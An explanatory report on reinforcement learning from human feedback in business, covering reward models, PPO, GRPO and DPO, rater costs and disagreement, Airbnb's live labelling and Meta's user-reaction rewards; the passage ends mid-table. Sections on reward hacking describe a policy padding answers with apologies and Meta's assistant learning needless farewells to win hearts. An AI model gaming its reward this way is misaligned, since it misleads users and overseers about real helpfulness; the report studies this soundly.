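# Reinforcement learning from human feedback in business, and the move from human supervision to automated feedback

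## How reinforcement learning from human feedback works and what people do in it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments of its outputs. In reinforcement learning, a system produces an output, receives a numerical reward, and changes so that outputs with high rewards become more likely. In a video game, the reward can be the score. A reply to a customer or a line of advertising has no such score, so RLHF creates one. People compare outputs, a second model learns to predict their judgments, and its predictions serve as the reward.

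Engineers call the model being trained the policy, because they treat it as a rule for choosing outputs. They call the model that predicts people's judgments the reward model. RLHF became widely known through OpenAI's ChatGPT. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) now treats it as one part of post-training, the work developers do on a language model after it has learned to predict text from the internet. The other main parts are fine-tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which come from a check, such as whether an output passes a test.

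The method started with simulated robots and Atari games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed people pairs of video clips, one to two seconds long, and asked which behaviour looked better. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, a simulated robot could do repeated backflips, a behaviour that is hard to capture in a handwritten reward formula. People judged less than 1% of what the systems did, and the reward model scored the rest. This made the method affordable. For one Atari game, the team estimated that labour cost about $36 at the US minimum wage and computing cost about $25.

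Five years later, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues applied the same idea to a general-purpose language model at OpenAI in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). They called the result InstructGPT. Raters preferred answers from its smallest version, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

### From a customer's message to a preference pair

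For example, an online kitchenware shop might want an assistant to answer its customers. One customer writes that a kettle stopped working 40 days after delivery and asks for a refund. The shop takes back unwanted goods for 30 days but refunds faulty ones for a year, so the customer qualifies if the shop can find the order.

The loop begins with prompts, messages of the kind the assistant will have to answer. The shop can take them from its archive once it has removed names and addresses. OpenAI drew most of InstructGPT's prompts from people who were trying out earlier versions on its website, kept at most 200 from any one user, and filtered out personal information. For the first version, it had to ask its contractors to make up prompts, because few people were sending the model instructions yet. The contractors also wrote model answers, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on these before starting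 reinforcement learning. Without this fine-tuning, the policy might continue the customer's message instead of replying to it.

Next the policy writes several answers to the kettle message. A language model picks its words partly at random, so the answers differ. Say there are four:

- A explains that faulty goods qualify for a year and asks for the order number.
- B apologises at length and refuses, citing the 30-day limit.
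- C promises the money at once, without asking for an order.
- D does what A does, in two short sentences.

A rater now ranks the answers, following written instructions. The rater could also score each answer out of ten, but different raters may give the same answer different scores. Bergmann, in *What is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF)?*, an explainer from IBM, considers it prohibitively difficult to get every rater to score by the same standard. Christiano and colleagues likewise found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores.

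Ranking also yields many comparisons each time a rater reads a set of answers. The roughly 40 contractors who worked on InstructGPT ranked four to nine answers at a time. Any two answers in a ranking form a preference pair, which is two outputs for the same prompt with a record of which one the rater judged better. Four answers give six pairs, and nine give 36.

Lambert points out that the chosen answer in a pair need not be correct, only better than the other one. If all four answers had misstated the shop's rules, the rater would still have produced six pairs, and the reward model would have learned to favour the least bad of them.

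### Turning comparisons into a score

The reward model is usually a language model too, often a copy of the fine-tuned starting model, with its last layer changed so that it puts out a single number for a prompt and an answer. To get from comparisons to numbers, developers rely on a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, then

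P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 1. The difference is 1, and 1 / (1 + e^−1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts a 73% chance that a rater will prefer A. Scores of 12 and 11 would lead to the same prediction, since only the difference counts. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of three gives 95%. Elo ratings in chess use the gap between two players' points in much the same way to estimate how likely one is to beat the other.

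Training adjusts the reward model's scores until its predictions fit the raters' choices. For each pair, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the rater's actual choice. If the rater preferred A, the loss is −log 0.73, or about 0.31. If the rater preferred B, the loss is −log 0.27, or about 1.31, and training makes a larger correction, lowering A's score and raising B's.

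*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the formula as a modelling assumption. Under this assumption, each answer has one underlying quality, and people's choices are noisy measurements of it. The resulting scores can hide a real division among customers. If half of the shop's raters firmly prefer the brief answer D and the other half firmly prefer the fuller A, the best-fitting scores for A and D are equal, exactly as they would be if nobody could tell the two apart.

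### Training the policy against the score

Once the reward model is trained, the next stage can run without people. The policy takes a prompt and writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Ouyang and colleagues used 31,000 prompts for this stage, none with human labels, so even the original form of reinforcement learning from human feedback automated most of the scoring.

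The policy does not simply chase the highest score, though. The usual objective is to maximise the average of

r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer and r is its reward. π(y|x) is the probability that the current policy writes y in reply to x, and π₀(y|x) is the probability that the starting model would have done so. The second term is called the KL penalty because its logarithm, averaged over many answers, gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The penalty discourages the policy from moving far from the starting model's behaviour, and the developer chooses its weight, β.

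The first term moves the policy away from its starting behavior. Without it, the assistant would go on refusing valid refunds as often as before. The second term keeps the policy from drifting too far from ordinary answers. The reward model learned from people's comparisons of such answers, so its scores are unreliable for text that is very different.

Suppose β is 0.1. Answer A has a reward of 3, and the current policy is 20 times as likely to write it as the starting model was. The natural logarithm of 20 is about 3, so after the penalty A scores 3 − 0.3 = 2.7. Answer B opens with repeated apologies, which raise its reward to 3.5, but the policy has become about 22,000 times as likely to write it. The natural logarithm of 22,000 is about 10, so B scores 3.5 − 1 = 2.5, which is lower than A's score despite B's higher reward.

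The nine apologies are a case of reward hacking, which means raising the reward in a way its designers did not intend, without doing the task better. This can happen because the reward model's score is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what the company wants. Lambert's examples are long, confident-sounding answers that are no more helpful, and the repetition of rare words that happen to raise the score. The related term over-optimisation means training against a proxy past the point where the real goal stops improving. The reward still rises after that point, so a team that watches only the reward will not notice the problem.

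A KL penalty limits how far the policy can move from the reference model, but it does not correct errors in the reward. For example, a courteous reply that gives the wrong refund period reads much like any other support message. If the reward model rates such replies highly, the policy can learn to produce them with only a small KL penalty.

Developers add other terms when they expect a particular problem. When Meta trained a model to write variations of advertisers' text, Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) also subtracted a penalty for length, because the model tended to write advertisements that were too long (*Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*). According to Lambert, most RLHF systems in 2026 still use a KL penalty, but many developers who train on verifiable rewards have switched it off. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement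 Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) names two open model families, GLM-4.5 and Olmo, whose developers left out the KL penalty.

### PPO, GRPO and DPO

The objective fixes what training should maximise and leaves open how. Three algorithms come up again and again in company reports.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is the algorithm used to train InstructGPT and Meta's advertising model. (Christiano's team used two older algorithms in the 2017 work, although Bergmann credits that work with PPO.) An extra model, the value function, estimates the reward an answer will get, and the advantage is the actual reward minus this estimate. PPO makes the words of an answer more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. It also limits how much the policy gains from changing on any one batch of answers. To do this, it compares each word's probability under the updated policy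 with its probability under the version that wrote the batch. If the limit is 20%, PPO stops raising the probability of a word with a positive advantage once that probability has risen by more than 20% on that batch. This limit applies to each update, whereas the KL penalty measures the total distance from the starting model.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced, needs less memory because it has no value function. The policy writes a group of answers to the same prompt, and GRPO compares each answer's score with the group's average. Suppose a scorer gives 1 to an answer that applies the shop's rules correctly and 0 to any other, and answers A, B, C and D score 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean is 0.5, so A and D are 0.5 above it and B and C are 0.5 below. GRPO divides these differences by the group's standard deviation, also 0.5, to get advantages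 of +1, −1, −1 and +1. Training then makes A and D more likely and B and C less likely. If all four had scored 1, every advantage would be zero and the reward would contribute nothing to training on that prompt. If only A had been correct, its advantage would have been about +1.7 and the others' about −0.6, so training reinforces a correct answer more strongly when correct answers are rare in the group.

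Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains the policy directly on the preference pairs. For the policy that best satisfies the objective above, the reward of an answer equals β · log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) plus a quantity that depends only on the prompt. That quantity cancels because the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. Developers can therefore replace the reward model's scores with the policy's own probabilities and train the policy to raise the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) calls DPO a standard alternative for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. DPO is much simpler to run, but in its basic form the policy learns from a fixed set of pairs, often written by other or earlier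 models, and gets no feedback on its new answers. Lambert reports that several comparisons put DPO slightly behind the reinforcement learning methods, but he still recommends that most practitioners start with it.

### Testing, release and fresh data

Before customers see the new assistant, the shop should test it on messages that were not used in training. Ouyang's team tested their model on prompts from customers whose data they had kept out of training, and they also ran standard language tests. The language tests showed that RLHF had made the model worse at some skills it already had, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Mixing some of the original training text back in reversed most of these losses. A support assistant could likewise get better at handling refunds and worse at answering questions about delivery times, and the shop would miss the decline if it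 tested only refund messages.

Tests on stored messages cannot show how customers will react, so companies use A/B tests, which randomly assign users to one of two versions and compare the results. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at Meta built 15 successive versions of a model for chatting with AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team first evaluated each new version offline. In week-long A/B tests after the public launch, seven of eight new versions raised user engagement; the other did not, although it had passed the same kind of offline evaluation.

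After release the loop has to start over, because the changed policy writes answers unlike those the raters compared, and the reward model goes out of date. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their comparisons at the beginning, the system sometimes learned to avoid losing points in the table-tennis game Pong but not to win any, and it played endless rallies that repeated the same moves. Collecting comparisons throughout training allowed the reward model to learn about such behaviour as it appeared.

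The remedy is on-policy data, meaning outputs from the version of the model now being trained. In practice, companies use something close to it. Most of InstructGPT's comparisons involved answers from the fine-tuned starting model, and some involved answers from later versions. Meta's team rebuilt one of its training sets from the latest user traffic for every new version. The shop would likewise pay raters to judge each new version of its assistant on its answers to new complaints.

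### Five human tasks

People work at several points in this loop, so a firm that claims to have "fully automated" it may mean any of five things.

Someone has to set the standard for a good answer. For the shop, that means deciding whether a missing order number should stop a refund, and how much longer a reply can be to make it warmer. Ouyang's team faced a harder conflict, between helping a user and refusing a harmful request. They told raters to put helpfulness first when producing training data, and truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. They also acknowledged that the result reflects the preferences of a specific group, mostly their raters and researchers. Some companies now publish their standards, as OpenAI does in its Model Spec and Anthropic in its constitution for Claude. If this task were fully automated, no person would decide what a good answer is. Using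 a business figure as the reward does not fully automate it, because someone still sets the standard by choosing the figure. Meta's advertising team, for example, chose clicks over purchases because purchases were too rare to give a steady signal.

Most people think of human feedback as scoring outputs. The reward model already does most of the scoring, so full automation here means only that people no longer supply the comparisons from which the reward model learns. An AI judge (a language model that scores another model's outputs) or a program replaces them.

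People also check the reward model that does the scoring. Ouyang's team divided their raters into five groups, trained reward models on four, and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the choices of unfamiliar raters 69.6% of the time, against 72.4% for raters whose judgments they had trained on. Two raters agreed with each other about 73% of the time, so on this evidence a reward model predicted a rater's choice nearly as well as another rater would. The test could not show whether the raters were right. To automate this checking fully, a firm would have one automatic scorer audit another. Meta's chat team partly did this by judging new versions with two differently built reward models, which makes it harder for a policy to exploit a quirk of one. However, both learned from the same human preference data, so an error in that data could affect both.

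Deciding whether to release a version requires weighing different kinds of effects, such as better refund answers against slower replies. A firm could automate the decision by releasing any version that scores above a threshold. People would still have set that threshold, perhaps before anyone had thought of the failure that matters for the version being judged.

The last task, approving the model's actions in use, is not part of training, so a firm can automate the training feedback and still have people approve actions, or the other way round. Meta took the preference pairs for its advertising model from records of clicks on past advertisements, without raters comparing texts, but advertisers still see each suggestion and can use, edit or ignore it. The kitchen shop could instead pay people to judge thousands of answers during training, then let the assistant send refunds without anyone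 checking them. A mistake such as answer C would then cost the shop money as soon as the assistant made it, so the shop might let the assistant settle only small claims alone and pass the rest to an employee.

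## Feedback from employees and paid raters

The kitchenware shop needs people to compare its assistant's answers. It can hire outside raters who follow written guidelines, pay specialists such as consumer lawyers, or ask its own support staff to label answers while they deal with customers. These groups differ in price and in how much they know about each case.

### What a judgment costs

AI companies often find raters through intermediaries. One of these, the San Francisco start-up Mercor, hired 30,000 contractors in 2025. The contractors use rubrics (detailed written lists of criteria) to grade a model's attempts at tasks such as drafting a legal brief. Mercor advertised hourly rates from $10 for bilingual workers to $150 for finance experts and put its average at $86, according to Angelo (2026) in *Chief people officers—and Jamie Dimon—say AI can’t learn ‘human skills’*. It was then paying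 out about $2 million a day. By August 2026 its daily payments had passed $4 million, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). Two months later recruiters were offering civil rights attorneys $400 an hour, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026).

General labelling pays much less, and its rates can fall. Futurism's *Short Changed* reports that Mercor closed a Meta project that had employed about 5,000 labellers at a base rate of $21 an hour, then offered them very similar work starting at $16.

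The cost of human feedback depends as much on how long each task takes as on the hourly wage. The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* describes a project in which at least 300 people earned $100 an hour for writing answers that OpenAI used to improve its models. Each question took about two hours, so one answer cost about $200 in pay alone.

Comparing finished work is slow too. For *GDPval*, an OpenAI benchmark, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) asked professionals to compare documents made by AI models with documents made by people in the same occupation. Each comparison took over an hour. The team collected nine comparisons for each of 220 tasks, or 1,980 per model. At Mercor's average rate, that would cost at least $170,000 per model. OpenAI also trained a faster, cheaper automated grader, but the team still recommends using experts.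 The grader agreed with the experts 66% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 71% of the time.

### Guidelines and disagreement

Rater guidelines turn a company's standard into rules for close cases. Under the shop's guidelines, for example, raters might have to prefer any answer with the right refund period to one with the wrong period, even if the wrong answer is more courteous.

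The wording of instructions to raters can change the results substantially. For *Multimodal RewardBench*, Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad (2025) offered experts $250 an hour to judge AI answers about images, with three experts on each item. In pilot rounds, some experts objected to details that could not be confirmed from the picture, such as whether a liquid on a garage floor was water or oil. The team rewrote the instructions to focus on major errors and omissions. All three experts then agreed on whether an answer was correct 75% of the time, up from 61%. The team also discarded comparisons on which the experts split three ways or saw no difference. That makes sense for a benchmark, but data filtered this way would include few close calls for training a reward model.

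Raters make some errors even when they follow the guidelines. Longer answers look more helpful to them, fluent wrong answers look right, and their standards drift over time. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends controlling for length, checking facts, and using calibration tasks and periodic audits to catch drift.

Companies usually judge the quality of labels by how often raters agree, but raw percentages make labels look more reliable than they are, because two people who guess will sometimes agree. *RideWay* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that handle ride-hailing requests, used interns and employees who label data as part of their jobs. Two of them agreed on 18 of 23 pairs, or 78%, while chance alone would have produced about 37% agreement. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.66. With only 23 pairs, a few different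 choices would have changed it substantially.

Expert raters also disagree. HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical answers, asks physicians whether an answer meets a given criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, found that the physicians split on 22.5% of cases. They marked criteria as met 77% of the time, so two physicians answering at random in that proportion would have split on about 35%. Removing the votes of the seven most atypical physicians lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points. Genuine medical uncertainty had no measurable effect. Missing context or an ambiguous question more than doubled the odds of a split, but explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Most of the rest was specific to the individual case.

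Experts sometimes disagree on principle. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists used a shared rubric to rate 360 AI responses to messages about mental health. The intraclass correlation, roughly the share of variation in the ratings that comes from the responses themselves, ranged from 0.09 to 0.30. Researchers usually want at least 0.40. The psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. In interviews, one prioritized safety, another prioritized keeping the person engaged, and the third gave weight to the person's culture. Averaging their ratings would hide this, just as equal scores for answers A and D hid the division among the shop's raters. A study of three psychiatrists cannot show how common such disagreements are, but where they occur, clearer instructions will not settle them unless the company first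 decides which approach it wants.

More basically, raters may have no preference to report. People asked about an unfamiliar moral question may make up an answer on the spot. When Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, removed the most inconsistent raters from existing data, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. If a company pays for more ratings of this kind, the average becomes steadier but still depends on whose ratings the company keeps.

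### Labelling during customer support at Airbnb

A rater who reads a stored message often lacks the order history, the current policy and the customer's later replies, all of which are available to the person handling the case. Airbnb therefore moved labelling into its support work in a pilot described in *Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). The agents in the title are people who answer customers' messages.

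When a customer writes, one model searches some ten thousand documents and returns 75 candidates. A second model ranks these and keeps the best eight, and a third drafts replies from them. The support agent sees two drafts and records four things:

- which draft is better, and whether slightly, clearly or significantly;
- whether they would use it, with a reason in their own words;
- whether each document behind the draft was relevant;
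- what knowledge was missing, such as a policy or an unwritten practice they needed to help the customer.

The first two kinds of annotation improve the drafting model, and the other two improve search and ranking. Airbnb trained the drafting model with odds ratio preference optimisation, which, like DPO, trains directly on preference pairs and so is not, strictly speaking, reinforcement learning.

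Forty agents labelled more than 5,000 cases, about 11 a day each. They had time to label because they worked on a message channel where customers expect a reply within hours. Zhao and colleagues report that these agents stayed about as productive as those who did no labelling. The median times for the four annotations add up to just under six minutes a case, or about an hour a day. The mean times add up to nearly 16 minutes a case, or almost three hours a day. Agents who spent three hours a day labelling would have fallen behind in their other work, so the means probably include time when the form was left open. At 11 cases a day each, the labelling would have taken about 12 working days, and the team acknowledges that the study was short and that agents might tire of labelling.

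Previously, labellers worked through logs and simulated conversations in spreadsheets and a separate labelling tool, and each model update took three months. Airbnb cut this to weeks by collecting labels from daily work and automating the retraining pipeline. This may be the pilot's most useful result for a business whose policies keep changing, because corrections reach the models before they go out of date.

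The labels also scored better on what the team calls agreement, which is how consistent an agent's labels are with the reply that agent sent, not how often two raters agree. Human reviewers and a language model looked for conflicts, such as preferring draft A and then sending draft B. Agreement rose from 0.635 offline to 0.832 online for preferences, from 0.721 to 0.775 for the decision to use a draft, and from 0.436 to 0.923 for the relevance of documents. People who have just sent a reply will tend to label in line with it, whether or not the reply was right. The gain for preferences is also uncertain, because in a later experiment with about 2,000 cases and the same labelling tool, the comparable score was only about 0.67, close to the offline figure.

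Airbnb then compared its existing models with versions trained further on offline labels and versions trained on live labels:

| Measure | Existing models | Offline labels | Live labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of relevant documents found in the top 75 | 0.634 | 0.670 | 0.708 |
| Share of the top eight documents that were relevant | 0.357 | 0.394 | 0.410 |
| Helpfulness of replies | 0.658 | 0.691 | 0.713 |
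| Overlap with the sources people cited | 0.097 | 0.112 | 0.134 |
| Correctness of replies | 0.851 | 0.868 | 0.882 |

Live labels did better than offline labels on every measure, but offline labels had already produced 60% of the gain in helpfulness. The test cases came from the live pilot, so they favoured the models trained on its data. Two automated evaluators, a model trained on staff preferences and a set of GPT-4 prompts, scored helpfulness. Each agreed with expert judgments about 80% of the time, so a difference of 0.022 between live and offline labels is weak evidence by itself.

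The retrained model also did better on two measures that did not use automated scoring. In direct comparisons, people preferred its reply 60% of the time and the old model's 33% of the time. Agents also adopted its drafts 4.5% more often. So the retraining very probably helped. It is less clear how much of the benefit came from labelling live rather than offline, and results from one company's English-language support may not apply to another's.

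The benefit also depends on the starting model. When the team trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on the live data, its helpfulness score rose from 0.37 to 0.64. The score of a Llama model with 70 billion parameters rose only from 0.63 to 0.64. A company starting from a strong model may therefore gain little in general helpfulness from labels like these.

Agents can prefer a reply that they wouldn't send, so it helped to record which drafts they used as well as which they preferred. Training on clear preferences alone raised helpfulness from 0.694 to 0.766 but made the model cite its sources less accurately. When the team kept only preferred drafts that agents had also used, helpfulness rose less, to 0.718, but citations became more accurate than before.

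### Why missing knowledge still needed people

Airbnb had already automated much of the work of checking and using the labels. A language model checked them for conflicts and filtered out unreliable examples, removing 14.3% of the data for search and ranking and 34.5% for drafting. Retraining and much of the evaluation also ran automatically. People made the original judgments, reviewed a sample of them, and decided what to send to each customer.

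The filter may account for more of the improvement than the live setting does. Without the filter, live and offline labels produced the same scores, to three decimal places, for both document measures and for citations. If these scores are correct, live labelling improved them only in combination with the filter. But three exact matches are odd, and a copying error in the results could also explain them.

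To justify using an AI verifier, Zhao and colleagues report a correlation above 0.90 between its scores and those of human reviewers. The eight pairs of averages they publish, covering four kinds of annotation at two different times, alone give a correlation of 0.90. A correlation between averages shows that people and the verifier rated the same kinds of label as reliable, but not that they rejected the same individual labels. For missing-knowledge annotations recorded after the conversation, human reviewers gave the agents a score of 70%, while the verifier gave them 58%.

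Missing knowledge was also the only annotation that the team would not let a language model originate. A judge can compare two drafts using only the drafts and the case, but identifying missing knowledge requires knowing something that isn't in the documents. Suppose the kettle's maker replaces faulty lids free of charge, and the shop's staff know this only from a phone call. A verifier could detect that the documents contain nothing about lids, but it could not supply the fact that the maker replaces them for free.

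This knowledge also fades quickly. In the later experiment, some agents labelled during the conversation and others afterwards. Timing made almost no difference to preferences, adoption or relevance, but the score for missing knowledge was 76.5% during the conversation and 63.9% afterwards. The team therefore recommends recording gaps at once if customers can wait a little, and leaving the other three annotations until after the reply.

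Airbnb left this task to people because it requires what the team calls operational nuance, and did not test how well a model would do it. A newer model with access to every past conversation could probably find many practices that agents often mention but that are missing from the documents. It would still miss anything nobody had typed, so a business would have to ask its staff about that.

### What raters cannot know

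Raters judge an answer by their own preferences, which may differ from those of customers. Airbnb's agents might favour a reply that is easy to edit or closes a case quickly, while a guest locked out of a flat wants a phone number. The pilot did not measure customer outcomes, but Zhao and colleagues list customer satisfaction and how long cases take to resolve among the measures for future work.

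Raters also judge an answer before anyone has acted on it. They can tell whether it gives a shop's refund rules correctly, but not whether the customer will find the order number, get the money and shop there again. Jafari and colleagues point out that in mental health the consequences may take months or years to appear, and that the same response can help one person and harm another because of traits the rater cannot see. Adding raters does not solve this, since they all read the same text before its effects are known. To learn those effects, a company has to follow what customers do next. Some companies train directly on users' reactions, but a user may be pleased with a wrong answer.

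## Feedback from users' reactions in chat products

When a customer taps a heart under a reply from a shop's AI assistant, the shop gets a free judgment from someone with a real problem to solve. The tap is a user signal, an action in the product that a company treats as evidence of quality. Sending another message or coming back the next day can also be signals. To turn a signal into a reward, a company trains a model to predict it, then combines that model's score with other rewards when training the assistant. The company runs an A/B test to see whether users react more often.

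Chai Research, which runs a platform for social chatbots, was early to try this. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company trained a reward model on labels collected automatically from users' behaviour and, without changing the chatbot itself, used it to discard low-scoring replies before anyone saw them. In A/B tests on groups of 10,000 new users, average conversation length rose by up to 70% and retention by more than 30%. Meta later went further and trained the policy on such a reward.

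### Predicting a Love reaction

Users of Meta AI, Meta's general assistant, can press and hold a reply and choose a heart, which Meta calls a Love reaction. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses this signal because its meaning is clear, it is plentiful, and it correlates with retention. New users whose share of loved replies on the first day was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. For the same increase in thumbs-up, the odds were 5% higher. These correlations don't show that getting more hearts would keep more users, because people who enjoy chatbots probably both give more hearts and stay longer. A later A/B test could have settled this, but the team published no retention results from it.

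About 0.1% of the assistant's messages get a Love reaction. Han and colleagues therefore built a training set of a million replies in which 10% had a Love reaction, and trained a small Llama model to estimate the probability of one from the reply and up to ten earlier turns. When the model scores two random replies, one with a Love reaction and one without, it scores the one with the reaction higher 85% of the time.

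That figure overstates how well the model can judge a reply, because the two replies usually come from different conversations. A user who has just written "thank you so much" may tap the heart whatever the assistant says next. Raters avoid this problem because they compare several answers to the same message. To test how much the lack of pairs matters, the team took a public set of rater comparisons and removed one answer from each pair. Accuracy fell by only 3%. But raters had judged every pair in that test, whereas users choose when to react.

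Most users never react. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) treats a signal as depending on both whether the user likes the answer and whether the user bothers to act. A missing heart can therefore mean that the user did not like the answer or simply did not react to it. In the Love model's training data, every reply without a heart is labeled as a negative example, whatever the reason.

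The people who do react are also unrepresentative. Suppose 800 of the shop's 1,000 customers are satisfied, and 1% of the satisfied customers and 10% of the others click a thumb. The shop receives 8 thumbs-up and 20 thumbs-down, so only 29% of the reactions are positive even though 80% of customers are satisfied. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, simulated this problem on a public dataset and found that the plain average missed true quality by 25 to 43 percentage points. Their correction, which estimates response rates for each topic, cut the error to between 4 and 13 points, but it worked only when they also supplied rough figures for how often users click thumbs-up and how much more often they click thumbs-down.

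Still, a biased score can be useful if it ranks new versions correctly. Han and colleagues scored ten earlier versions of the assistant on 10,000 fixed prompts. The average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in Love reactions measured in A/B tests. None of the ten versions had been trained directly on Love reactions, so the result shows that the score can compare ordinary versions, but not whether it still ranks versions correctly once a policy is trained against it.

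Even without such training, a predictor that has been accurate can become unreliable. *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (Li, Nath and colleagues, 2026) tests another Meta predictor, which estimates whether a user will return within six hours. On 286 earlier comparisons between versions, its raw score pointed clearly in the wrong direction 8 times. On 113 later comparisons, it pointed clearly in the wrong direction 31 times and was right 24 times. All 31 errors came from comparisons between models of different capability tiers. A formula that combined the score with the tier and other information made no such errors on the same 113 comparisons, but it did little better than the raw score when comparing models of the same tier.

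### What the Love reward changed

Han and colleagues trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Each version used a helpfulness reward with weight 0.7 and a safety reward with weight 0.3, both learned from raters' comparisons. The Love reward had a weight of 0 in one version, 0.1 in another and 0.3 in the third. For each prompt, the policy generated four answers, and the training algorithm updated the policy towards the highest-scoring answer, subject to a KL penalty. The team then randomly assigned users to the three versions and collected at least a million prompts for each version.

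| Measure | No Love reward | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Love reactions per million replies | about 1,000 | about 1,097 | about 1,280 |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Love reactions rose by 9.7% at the lower weight and 28% at the higher one, while the helpfulness score fell by about 4% and 16%. The percentage drops in helpfulness are hard to interpret because only differences between Bradley-Terry scores are meaningful. If Meta did not rescale the scores, the gap of 0.07 at the lower weight corresponds to raters preferring the original version's answer about 52% of the time, which is a small loss. The gap of 0.25 at the higher weight corresponds to about 56%, a moderate loss.

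The 9.7% gain is less certain than it looks. Meta randomised users, but its significance test treats every prompt as an independent trial. One person may send dozens of prompts and love many of the replies, so a million prompts from repeat users carry less information than a million from different people. The test gives a p-value of 0.034 and a 95% interval from just under 1% to about 19%. If clustering by user raised the variance by only 17%, the result would no longer be significant at the 5% level. The 28% gain would remain significant even if the variance were eight times as large.

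The extra hearts came mostly from role-play, relationship support and casual chat. Replies became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but did not get longer. The team found that the Love model was poor at telling factual answers from false ones, and concluded that the model would probably help only with tone or style.

The Love model also gave low scores to some justified refusals, since users seldom react to a refusal with a heart. Filtering the training data barely helped, so the team relied on the separate safety reward. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, found a related pattern in public chat logs, where users tended to praise models for answering improper requests. Some did so to encourage a model to carry out harmful tasks.

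### Why the model learned farewells

Users often give a heart as they leave. In the Love model's training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have one, so the model correctly predicted more hearts for farewells. In an ordinary conversation, a satisfied user decides to leave, the assistant says goodbye, and the user taps the heart. Using the prediction as a reward in training caused a problem because the policy can say goodbye without first satisfying the user.

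Some of the resulting replies made no sense. In one example, a user greeted the assistant, and it replied that it had been nice chatting and wished the user a wonderful day. In another, a user typed gibberish several times, and the assistant said goodbye each time. Both versions trained on the Love reward asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. A support assistant with this habit would say goodbye to the owner of the broken kettle instead of asking for the order number.

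Farewells can explain only a small part of the extra hearts, however. If messages with "bye" were still twice as likely to get a heart, raising their share from 0.72% to 2.8% would lift the overall Love rate by about 2%, while the measured increase was 28%. The warmer tone probably accounted for much more of the increase. The excess farewells were therefore easy to notice in the text, but would have been almost impossible to detect from the Love rate alone.

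Han and colleagues report visible reward hacking only at the higher weight, where the assistant repeated its goodbyes. The lower weight, which they preferred, reduced the problem but did not remove it. The share of replies with "bye" still nearly tripled, and follow-up questions halved.

The set-up made the problem more likely because each of the three reward models had its own set of prompts. Only the Love model scored answers to Love prompts, so a needless farewell lost no points for being unhelpful. As future work, the team suggests counting the Love score only for answers that also score high on helpfulness. A goodbye to someone who is leaving would then still earn the Love score, but a goodbye to someone who has just said hello should not.

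### Fifteen versions of a character chatbot

In Meta's CharacterFlywheel project, Nie and colleagues used reactions less directly. Their main reward came from a preference model trained on raters' comparisons. The team also trained models to predict five user signals: continuing the conversation within ten minutes, a Love reaction, a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down, and written feedback. It kept only the models for continuing and thumbs-up, and used them only to choose training data.

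For this step, a model writes several replies to each recent user message, and the best-scoring one becomes a fine-tuning example if it passes a threshold. The reinforcement learning that follows does not use the user signals. The Love experiment also picked the best of several answers, but over roughly 10,000 training steps, each starting from a policy that earlier steps had pushed towards hearts. When a signal only helps to select examples, its bias enters training once per model version, and the preference model's score dilutes it.

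The team's A/B tests compared each public version with the previous one on two measures of engagement. Breadth is the average share of days on which a user was active, and depth is the average amount of activity, such as messages sent, among active users. Before each test, the team also calculated separate win rates for prompts from users and from internal testers. A win rate is the share of prompts on which the preference model scored the new version's reply above the old one's.

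| Version | Change in breadth | Change in depth | Win rate, user prompts | Win rate, internal prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.4% | +3.5% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
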